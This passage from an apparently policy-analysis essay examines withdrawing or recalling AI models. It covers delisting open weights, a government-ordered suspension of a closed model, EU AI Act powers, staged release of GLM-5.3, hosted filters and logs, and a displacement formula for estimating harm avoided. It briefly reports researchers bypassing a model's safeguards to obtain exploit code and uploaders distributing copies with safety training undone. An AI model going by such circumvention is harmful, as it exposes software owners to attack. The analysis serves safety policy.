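Defenders of delisting reply that it can reduce the number of people a model reaches, even if copies survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for such models to be available "to one and all" through Hugging Face. Determined criminals can strip safeguards themselves, but distributing a model with the safeguards already removed makes it available to anyone who searches for it.

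There are good reasons to expect withdrawal to have some effect. Tutorials and news stories send newcomers to the official page. A re-upload may lack instructions, and a cautious person will wonder whether a stranger has tampered with the files. These small obstacles matter much more to someone acting on a whim than to a criminal group, which needs to find a good copy only once.

The GLM-5.3 case suggests that the effect also depends on which similar models remain available. If a platform removes one model but leaves a close substitute by the same uploader, a searcher loses perhaps a minute. Removing every similar model would hinder searchers more, but the platform would have to judge thousands of uploads and keep judging new ones. WizardLM-2 is an intermediate case because the model had few exact equivalents, but copies were easy to find after Microsoft removed the official source. There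 seem to be no published figures on how far downloads or misuse fell after either removal, so the claim that delisting reduces reach is plausible but unmeasured.

Delisting also has greater downsides than closing a chat page, because it affects researchers and programmers who don't depend on that page. Some of them defend computer networks against attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its own network. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs, but this did not work. Forensic analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack material, and he advises security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it. Hugging Face's business is distributing such models, so it has an interest in that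 conclusion, but its experience is still an example of a use that delisting would make harder.

The case for delisting Gemma to prevent accidental harm is weak. The people Google described were typing factual questions into a web page they had already lost access to. Delisting would do little more for them unless it also led app developers to stop using Gemma, which is unlikely for apps that already have a copy. For cyberattacks, the weights themselves are useful to attackers, so a platform has more reason to remove them even though this hurts legitimate users.

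### Switching off a closed model

A developer that has never released the weights is in a different position, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. On 9 June, it released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both versions for all customers to comply. It later explained that it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

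The shutdown also affected other companies' services. The software developer Simon Willison recorded a last successful request before the API began returning errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, and the cloud company Vercel suspended access to Fable through its own gateway. These customers had only sent requests to the model and had no copy of its weights, so nobody could upload Fable elsewhere, as volunteers had done with WizardLM-2 within hours.

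Anthropic could also repair the model it had switched off. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, or filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and on 1 July, 19 days after suspending Fable, Anthropic restored it with the new classifier applied to every user, whether they wanted it or not.

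Anthropic called the episode "recalling a commercial model", which is accurate for a closed model if nobody has stolen the weights. But a recall does not remove an ability that other models share. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was arguing against the order and had reason to stress this. If its results are right, someone who wanted only the help described in Amazon's report could have got it elsewhere throughout the 19 days. The recall removed access to whatever Fable and Mythos could do that other models couldn't. Anthropic says this was considerable for Mythos, which only selected defenders had been allowed to use.

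The order also raised the question of when a withdrawn model could return. Caffier (2026), in *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted*, reported that the administration wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, and that some experts doubted this was possible. The government eventually accepted a much better filter and closer cooperation. Blackburn's condition that Google keep its models shut until it could control them has the same difficulty. No developer can promise that a language model will never make a false statement about a person, so someone has to decide how rare such statements must become.

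Total control also harms customers, who can lose a product overnight for reasons unrelated to them. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained Mythos before the general restoration, while other users had to wait. A manager at the software security firm Black Duck said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on AI services that can vanish from the market. They can reduce that risk by keeping copies of open-weight models, which no government order to a developer can switch off. An effective shutdown of a closed model may therefore encourage some users to move to models that nobody can recall.

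### "Withdraw" and "recall" in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a power that seems to address Blackburn's complaint. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, as most language models can. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

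Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall, but for AI systems, not for models. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, explain the difference with ChatGPT, a system that combined a language model with a content filter. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop further supply of it on the market. Recalling a system means trying to get it back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. If the same meanings carry over to models, which is the natural reading of Article 93, they work very differently on a hosted model and on copied weights:

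| Measure | Developer's website and API | Developer's download page | Copies that other people hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer closes them | The developer delists the weights | Platforms can remove the re-uploads they find, but private copies remain |
| Recall | The developer switches the model off for every user | Delisting stops new downloads but recovers nothing | The developer can ask people to delete their copies, but can't check that they have |

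The definitions partly allow for this, because they cover measures that aim at a result, whether or not they achieve it. A developer could arguably comply with a recall by closing its API, delisting the weights, telling known customers to stop using them and asking platforms to take down copies, even if the model remained in wide use.

The law also has limited reach over the people who share copies. The Act treats something as available on the market when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even without charge. That covers a company that offers Gemma inside a product, but it may not cover a hobbyist who uploads a copy. A host outside Europe may ignore the Commission.

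The Commission also seems unlikely to use Article 93 over a case like Blackburn's. The strictest duties in the Act apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk to public health, security or fundamental rights, among other things, across society. As Gipiškis and colleagues note, the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold meant for very large models, not ones built to run on phones. National authorities have a separate power, under Article 79, to order the withdrawal or recall of an individual AI system that presents a risk. With Gemma, they could use it against a chat app that published false allegations, and the operator could remove the model or shut the app down. They would have to deal with such apps one at a time, but these apps are where the public is most likely to read a copied model's fabrications.

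## The case for keeping the hosted version open and supervised

Once copies of a model circulate, the developer controls only the version it offers through its own website and API. If it closes that version, only copies it can't supervise remain. This is an argument for keeping the hosted version open and using that control well.

The UK AI Security Institute (2025) notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer with private weights controls every point of access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses control over the copies but keeps control of its own service. Google could still have filtered Gemma's answers in AI Studio while other people ran Gemma elsewhere.

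### What a host can do

A filter on a hosted service covers every user without anyone having to install it. The Institute sees some value in publishing filters alongside weights, partly because app developers can build on them. But people who host the model themselves can leave the filter off, and those who intend to misuse it are the most likely to do so.

GLM-5.3 loses some of its protections when it is downloaded. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), its developer Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring need a host to run them, so a downloaded copy comes with only the training. By October, Hugging Face users were offering copies with most of that training undone.

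Logs let a host see patterns that no single request reveals. One question about a software flaw looks like ordinary security work, but hundreds from one account about different companies' systems may not. Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework from Z.ai and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, note that developers lose sight of these patterns when they release weights and can't trace a particular misuse to its source. As a partial substitute, they suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. A developer that still hosts its own open-weight model can make a better comparison because the hosted and downloaded models are the same. Closing the interface would end that comparison even if the misuse continued elsewhere.

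The logs would mostly capture misuse by careless people, though, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. Logging also drives away some honest users. A hospital, for example, may prefer to run a model on its own computers so that no outside company sees its patients' records.

A host that spots abuse can close the user's account, but it can't do this to someone who runs the weights themselves. Closing accounts works best when new ones are hard to get, which is one use for the "know your customer" checks on the Institute's list of tools. Without those checks, a banned user may be back in minutes with another email address.

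Hosts can also mark a model's output with a label in an image file or a watermark like the one in the Alpaca demo. These marks help social media platforms and fact-checkers recognise AI-generated material. Tse and colleagues explain that self-hosters can run a model without adding marks, and can strip out those that a developer tries to build into the weights. The Institute still finds marks useful for studying how AI-generated content spreads. But once people are running copies of the model that don't add marks, fact-checkers can't infer much from a missing mark.

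The greatest loss from withdrawing the hosted version may be the ability to repair the model. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and when Anthropic put a new classifier on Fable 5, every user got the change, which no developer can ensure for downloaded copies. Self-hosters can also accidentally damage a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened these safeguards.

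The Institute suggests that developers who pull a harmful model should replace it with a safer one, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This is much easier if the website stays open, because the developer can switch the model for every visitor instead of relying on former users to hear about the replacement and look for it.

### Who finds the faults

The scientists who exposed Galactica's invented references needed only a browser. Recognising many faults takes expertise that has little to do with computing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the US company Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test its Inkling models before it published their weights in 2026. One of these, Handshake AI, examined how the models responded to vulnerable users, including people asking about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A clinician with only a browser could judge those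 answers well.

Some tests require the weights. Researchers have learned that a model's refusals can depend on just the first few words of its reply, and Thinking Machines credits such findings to researchers' access to open weights. But fewer people can use the weights to examine how a model works than can test it through an open interface. A developer that withdraws the interface therefore keeps the research on the weights but loses most of the testing by this larger and more varied group.

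### Supervising before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can use the control it has as the model's host. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a more general one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework manages moderate risks through identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model. All of these measures require users to access the model through the developer. Tse and colleagues conclude that for open-weight models, much of the work of managing risk must be done before release or by others afterwards.

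Before release, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. It can also retrain the model as an attacker would and measure what the result can do. After release, the main remaining controls belong to the platforms that distribute the weights and the companies that host the model. Tse and colleagues call for identity checks and usage monitoring at these platforms and companies.

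One framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model's full weights because the risk is acceptable even if someone modifies the model to cause harm. A yellow-zone model calls for restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red-zone model should not be released in any form until the developer has reassessed it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework offers no equivalent of closing a website, only measures by platforms, hosts and others.

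Staged release means opening access in steps, so the developer can watch what happens at each step before taking the next. Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, widening it to the public under monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Early access lets defenders find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Monitored public access lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them.

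Thinking Machines adds hosted fine-tuning as a step between these and open weights, letting customers retrain a model on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It acknowledges that fine-tuning makes more serious misuse possible than an ordinary API does, but argues that the host can still monitor customers and cut them off. Tse and colleagues are more cautious, noting that customers can use fine-tuning to override a hosted model's safeguards.

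Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should justify each step or halt the process. These criteria matter because a staged release that the developer will complete on a fixed date, whatever it observes, mostly just delays the full release.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published only a small version, citing the risk that people would mass-produce misleading news and spam. Two larger versions followed. OpenAI lost some control of the timetable in August, when two computer science graduates published their own recreation of the full-size model. In November OpenAI published the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each version was free to download, so OpenAI was watching open use rather than supervising a hosted service.

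### GLM-5.3, hosted first

Z.ai came closer to the order that Thinking Machines describes. It built GLM-5.3 by further training an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and deliberately included practice at finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%.

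On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners were getting access in controlled environments. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported that Z.ai's coding subscribers could use the model the same day and that an API would follow. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, so access was not limited to vetted experts for long. But everyone who used the model in those two weeks did so on a service that Z.ai could supervise.

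Z.ai announced the release of the weights on 28 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files on Hugging Face to 25 August, which may be when Z.ai created the page, before opening it to the public.

| Stage | Who could use GLM-5.3 | What Z.ai could control |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Selected security partners | Who took part and the environment they worked in |
| From 14 August 2026 | Coding subscribers, followed by API customers | Filters, monitoring and accounts |
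| From 28 August 2026 | Anyone who could run the weights or find a host | Its own service, plus a licence condition on the largest hosts |

The clearest benefit of this order is that it gives defenders time. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the tests uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. A project benefits from the delay if its maintainers learn of a flaw and ship a fix before attackers have the weights.

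Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little extra time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Defenders already have that long to prepare for what open models will be able to do, and the delay added roughly a tenth. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. He finds it more notable that a company known for quick releases postponed one for this reason at all.

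A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters in August that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying the release of weights. Tse and colleagues later used GLM-5.3 in their framework as the example of a well-ordered release. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's assessment of itself.

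Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and do not plan to drop the requirement after two weeks. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the difference matters because a permanent check can still stop someone who turns to crime a year later.

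The same article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites July tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes, in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe result, running code of its choosing on a target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. This is only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

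Z.ai can't recall the model, whatever the delay achieved. It acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. noze had counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September. Z.ai's page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

### A licence condition for large hosts

Z.ai kept some influence over other hosts through the licence. Earlier GLM models came with the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people do almost anything with the files. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same but adds a condition for "Model as a Service" companies, which give others access to models for use or fine-tuning. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in total over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass Z.ai's security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially.

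One reason to move control to hosts is that a large cloud company could offer GLM-5.3 to far more people than a hobbyist with a server could. If the review required that company to filter requests and investigate abuse, many people who never used Z.ai's own service would still be using a supervised model.

The licence doesn't guarantee that. Under its terms, Z.ai will "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review, so a host can't tell from the text what it must do to pass. The definition of a model service excludes companies that only relay requests to another host, and products that build the model into particular features. Smaller hosts need no review, even if they have no filters. The condition also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded it more than four times as often as the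 larger model.

Z.ai describes the condition more narrowly than the licence words it. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai as saying that a company above the threshold needs a review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 itself as a service to others. As written, the licence requires a review before any commercial use by a company that runs a model service of any kind.

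The condition can also be read as commercial. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, discuss it as part of a trend among leading Chinese developers towards more restrictive licences. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that run or fine-tune the model for others to sign a commercial agreement, and MiniMax M3's requires an agreement above a certain revenue. Brand and Lambert note that Z.ai's threshold is very high by comparison, but criticise its licence for not defining "affiliates", which makes it harder for companies to know whether they can use the model.

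A revenue threshold is an odd measure of danger. The companies above it include those best able to pay for security staff, and they could also take the most business from Z.ai's own API. Z.ai would decide whether these competitors may sell its model. But revenue is easy to check and roughly indicates how many people a host can reach. Z.ai could be motivated by both safety and profit, and the review's requirements would help distinguish the two. A review that tested filters and abuse monitoring would serve safety even if Z.ai also profited from it.

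The condition does little to stop determined misuse, because some people ignore licences. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version, and a criminal host is unlikely to volunteer for a review. The licence can influence large, identifiable companies, which is useful because so many people rely on them.

### Reach and reputation

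Defenders of withdrawal can reply that the supervised interface also reaches the most people, so supervision has to prevent more harm than that extra reach causes. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, but the website has 20 times as many users as all the unfiltered copies combined. If both groups ask the same questions, the website still produces twice as many harmful answers as the copies.

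The reply is most persuasive for accidental harm. Filters can catch a request for malware much more easily than a plausible false statement, and most people who would be misled by a false answer will never run the weights themselves. But a developer can change a page instead of closing it. Google could have limited AI Studio's version of Gemma to programming tasks or blocked questions about named people. Meta could have stopped the Galactica demo from presenting its output as finished papers and added the error-reporting button that Sanseviero wanted. Such changes would have kept some public testing and made the pages less misleading.

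The case for keeping the supervised version open is stronger for casual misuse. A person who wants something offensive within a few minutes may give up when a filter blocks the request, and the service keeps a record of the attempt. Determined misusers are more likely to go elsewhere, though developers' published misuse reports show that some use services that log their activity. Tse and colleagues also warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since people have misused closed models through their public interfaces too.

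Stricter supervision can push honest users towards unsupervised copies. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its network in July 2026, guardrails prevented it from using the leading US models, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Cornelißen describes an open-source maintainer who could not get a commercial model to analyse a vulnerability in their own code. A host can reduce this problem by verifying defenders and giving them wider access, but that takes staff and time.

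The developer's name on the page makes the output more believable, which does harm when the output is false, but it also gives people someone to hold responsible. Blackburn knew to write to Google because she found the false story in a Google model. Someone who reads a similar story in an obscure app may not be able to find out which model produced it, let alone get it corrected.

That accountability gives developers a reason to repair the hosted version, but also a reason to close it. If critics judge developers mainly by their public demos, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to publish the weights and host nothing, which leaves nobody supervising the model.

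Supervision also requires a working filter and someone who reads the logs. Without them, the page gives misusers free computing and an easy interface, while the host gains little control. The Alpaca team was in roughly this position when it closed its demo. A small research group may not be able to afford better filters or people to investigate abuse. It could let a better-equipped host take over the public version, or put the page behind a login for a limited number of testers. If it can do neither, there is little case for keeping the page open.

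## How to estimate the harm a withdrawal avoids

Whether a withdrawal reduces harm depends on how much of the harm passes through the interface, how much of that continues elsewhere, and how much worse it becomes there. People on each side of the debate rarely state their assumptions about these quantities.

### The formula

Of all the harm that people's use of a model causes over a year, let s be the share that comes from use through the developer's interface. The remaining share, 1 − s, comes from downloaded copies and other hosts, and closing the interface doesn't affect it.

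When the interface closes, some of the misuse that passed through it stops and some continues by another route. The share that continues is the displacement rate, d. The severity multiplier, m, is the harm a displaced misuse does divided by the harm the same misuse did through the interface. It may be above 1, for example because a self-hosted copy has no filter, and it is below 1 if the substitute is safer or less capable.

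Closing the interface therefore removes a share s of the total harm and adds back s × d × m. The share of total harm avoided is:

s − sdm = s(1 − dm)

Withdrawal reduces harm if d × m is below 1 and increases it if d × m is above 1. The value of s changes only the size of the effect. If m is 3, withdrawal increases harm when more than a third of the misuse continues elsewhere.

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real model. Each case starts with 100 units of harm.

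| Case | s | d | m | Harm after closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy page, few misusers move | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 44 | 56% avoided |
| Quiet page, few misusers move | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3 | 96.5 | 3.5% avoided |
| Busy page, half the misuse moves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 140 | 40% added |

In this example, 80 of the 100 units of harm pass through the busy page before it is withdrawn. If a tenth of that misuse moves elsewhere after the withdrawal, its 8 units of harm triple to 24. Adding the 20 units that never involved the page gives a total of 44. If half the misuse moves instead, its 40 units triple to 120 and the total rises to 140.

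These results leave out the benefits that legitimate users lose, which a developer has to subtract separately. They also give the harm avoided as a share of the model's total harm, which can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Likewise, avoiding 3.5% of the harm from a model that helps ransomware gangs could matter more than avoiding 56% of the harm from one that invents references.

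### When displacement makes things worse

Criminologists have long studied the same problem. When police suppress crime in one place, offenders may move elsewhere or switch to another offence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives an example where a target area has 100 fewer crimes and a comparison area has 50 more, for a net reduction of 50. In the formula, d is 0.5 and m is 1. The guide calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, as when offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

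The reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin shows that dm can reach 1. In August 2010, a version designed to be harder to abuse replaced the original pill. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began climbing the next month and that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the change prevented. Their result gives only the product dm, which is enough to judge the change's net effect on deaths. It doesn't give d and m separately, since the same number of deaths could come from many people switching or from fewer people switching to something deadlier.

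The longer-term result was worse. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) compared states by how much non-medical OxyContin use they had before the reformulation. Deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine later rose disproportionately in states that had more of this use. Powell and Pacula concluded that the growth of illicit markets had raised the overall overdose rate. An estimate of dm made soon after a closure may therefore be too low.

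Addiction makes displacement unusually likely, so we can infer little from these figures about someone who used a chatbot on a whim. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, explains that addicts and career criminals tend to find new opportunities, whereas opportunists often stop. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one.

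Bans on online communities offer a closer comparison for m. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit acted against them. The researchers ask whether 50% less posting would be an improvement if each user became 10% more toxic. If harm is proportional to both the number of posts and their toxicity, dm is 0.55 and harm falls by 45%. However, the researchers describe the link between such measures and real-world harm as unclear.

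*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) reports a larger change in another case. Toxic messages made up about 20% of most users' posts in a banned Reddit community, but almost 40% on Voat, a less moderated site. If harm is proportional to that percentage, m is about 2, and a ban increases total harm once more than half the activity moves.

### Separate estimates for different users

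When the harm is accidental, few people who trusted a false summary will go looking for the weights, so d is near 0 and s is near 1. If s is 0.95, d is 0.02 and m is 1, closing the page avoids about 93% of the harm. This counts only harm from the same model. If other chatbots also count as routes, d could be close to 1, and m would depend on how often they mislead people. Suppose nine in ten users move to a chatbot that misleads them half as often. Then dm is 0.45, and closing the page still avoids 55% of the harm that passed through it.

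With determined misuse, d is near 1, so the result depends mainly on m. Suppose a fifth of this harm passes through the interface and 95% of it continues after the closure. If m is 1, the closure avoids 1% of the harm. If m is 1.5, because misusers switch to unfiltered copies, the closure increases the harm by 8.5%. But m could be below 1 for very large models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. A gang without those resources may have to use a weaker model.

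Casual misuse is harder to place, since d depends on whether another convenient service will allow what the closed one did.

Combining these groups into one average can give the wrong answer. Suppose 990 pranksters and ten fraudsters misuse a page. Each prankster does one unit of harm and each fraudster does 100, for a total of 1,990 units. When the page closes, a tenth of the pranksters find another route and do the same harm there. All ten fraudsters move to unfiltered copies and do twice as much. Total harm rises by about 5%, to 2,099 units, of which the fraudsters cause 2,000. An analyst using averages would expect harm to fall by nearly 90%, because only 109 of the 1,000 people have moved and d therefore appears to be about 11%.

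A more reliable method is to apply the formula to each group and add up the harm. This will matter more if AI increases what one person can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who today can use one car as a weapon but may in future control a fleet.

Averages can also mislead, as the Reddit studies show. After a mass ban of communities, *The Great Ban* (2024) found that the affected users who stayed on Reddit became 6.6% less toxic on average, but some became more toxic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched some members of the pro-Trump community r/The_Donald to accounts on its new site. These users had averaged 127 Reddit posts in the previous 120 days, compared with 37 for the community as a whole, so counting only the number of users who moved would understate how much activity moved. But the matched users posted less after moving,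 so assuming that all their old activity moved with them would overstate it.

Estimating these quantities for AI misuse is difficult even for specialists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the harm from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. A withdrawal would affect the number of attackers and attempts mainly through d, and the chance of success and the damage through m. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI changes these four factors in one scenario, and they disagreed much more about attackers, attempts and damage than about the chance of success.

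Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but argue that using numbers helps experts find where they disagree. A developer considering withdrawal also needs less precision, because the direction of the result depends only on whether dm is above or below 1.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The formula calculates marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between two situations. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst next examines the evidence for what open models add, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties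 and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images to be considerable, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and share the adapted model with non-experts. Their vulnerability assessment dates from February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 was writing working exploits. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

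Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover risks that nobody has thought of. It does allow different baselines, and the choice of baseline is crucial for withdrawal. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can compare a world with the model to a world without it. Once the weights are public, the developer can only choose whether to keep offering its interface, so the right baseline is a world where the weights are already public.

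The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether to close a page. In all three cases in the table, the model causes 100 units of harm while the page is open, so the three pages look equally bad compared with a world without the model. Compared with a world where the weights are public and the page is closed, the busy page adds 56 units if few misusers would move, and the quiet page adds 3.5. If half the misuse would move, the busy page prevents 40 units, so closing it would be a mistake.

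Even with this baseline, a developer that says its public interface makes no difference because the weights are already out is assuming that dm is 1, which needs evidence. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a similar argument from AI companies. Some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The researchers reply that misuse would stay the same only if misusers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They note that moving from a closed model to an open one may be costly, and they expect accidental harm to grow with the number of people exposed.

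The developer also should not use the same baseline when deciding whether to publish the next model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying only on such comparisons, particularly for open weights. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so every model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it.

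Even a correct estimate of marginal risk doesn't determine who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could say its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold them all liable.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that harm outside the interface stays the same after a withdrawal, but news of the withdrawal may send new people to the weights. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes how internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment, in 2022. Activity on its Telegram channel rose rapidly and sometimes exceeded activity on the forum, especially after publicity about the companies' actions.

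If publicity adds a share p of the original harm, the net share avoided becomes s(1 − dm) − p. Closing the quiet page in the table would increase harm overall if publicity added more than 3.5% of the original harm. For the busy page with few people moving, the threshold is 56%.

A withdrawal can also reduce harm elsewhere, for example if other hosts respond by improving their filters. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a review of 102 studies found diffusion in 27% of the examinations that looked for it and displacement in 26%. These percentages count how often researchers observed each effect, not how much crime moved, so 26% is not an estimate of d.

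Lost scrutiny is harder to include in the formula. When a visitor finds a fault in the model through the developer's page, everyone running a copy can be warned. If the page closes first, the fault may go unnoticed in those copies and cause harm later. The developer also stops receiving logs of new use, which could have helped it estimate s.

A withdrawal may also influence later releases. After a public failure, a developer might test its next model more thoroughly, keep the weights private for longer or skip the demo. The formula covers only the withdrawn model, though the effect on later models could be larger.

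### What each view needs to be true

The case for closing the interface holds only if most of the harm passes through the developer's page (a large s) and most of the people responsible would either stop or do less harm elsewhere (a dm well below 1).

The critics' claim that closing the page achieves little is true only if s is small or dm is close to 1. The survival of copies isn't enough to show this. In the case where the page is busy and few people move, closing it avoids more than half the harm, even though 44 units remain.

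The case for a supervised interface is strongest if dm is above 1 when the page closes. But the interface's filter also does net damage if the misusers it refuses move elsewhere as often as those who lose the whole page, and do as much extra harm there. The case for supervision therefore depends on refused users giving up more often, perhaps because the page is still useful to them for other things.

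Supervision can also be the better choice when dm is below 1. Suppose the busy page gets a filter that stops 90% of its harmful uses, and the people it refuses respond as they would if the page had closed. The filter avoids about 50% of total harm, compared with 56% for closing the page, and legitimate users keep their access. The developer has to judge whether that access is worth the additional six percentage points of harm.

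## Which route people take to misuse a model

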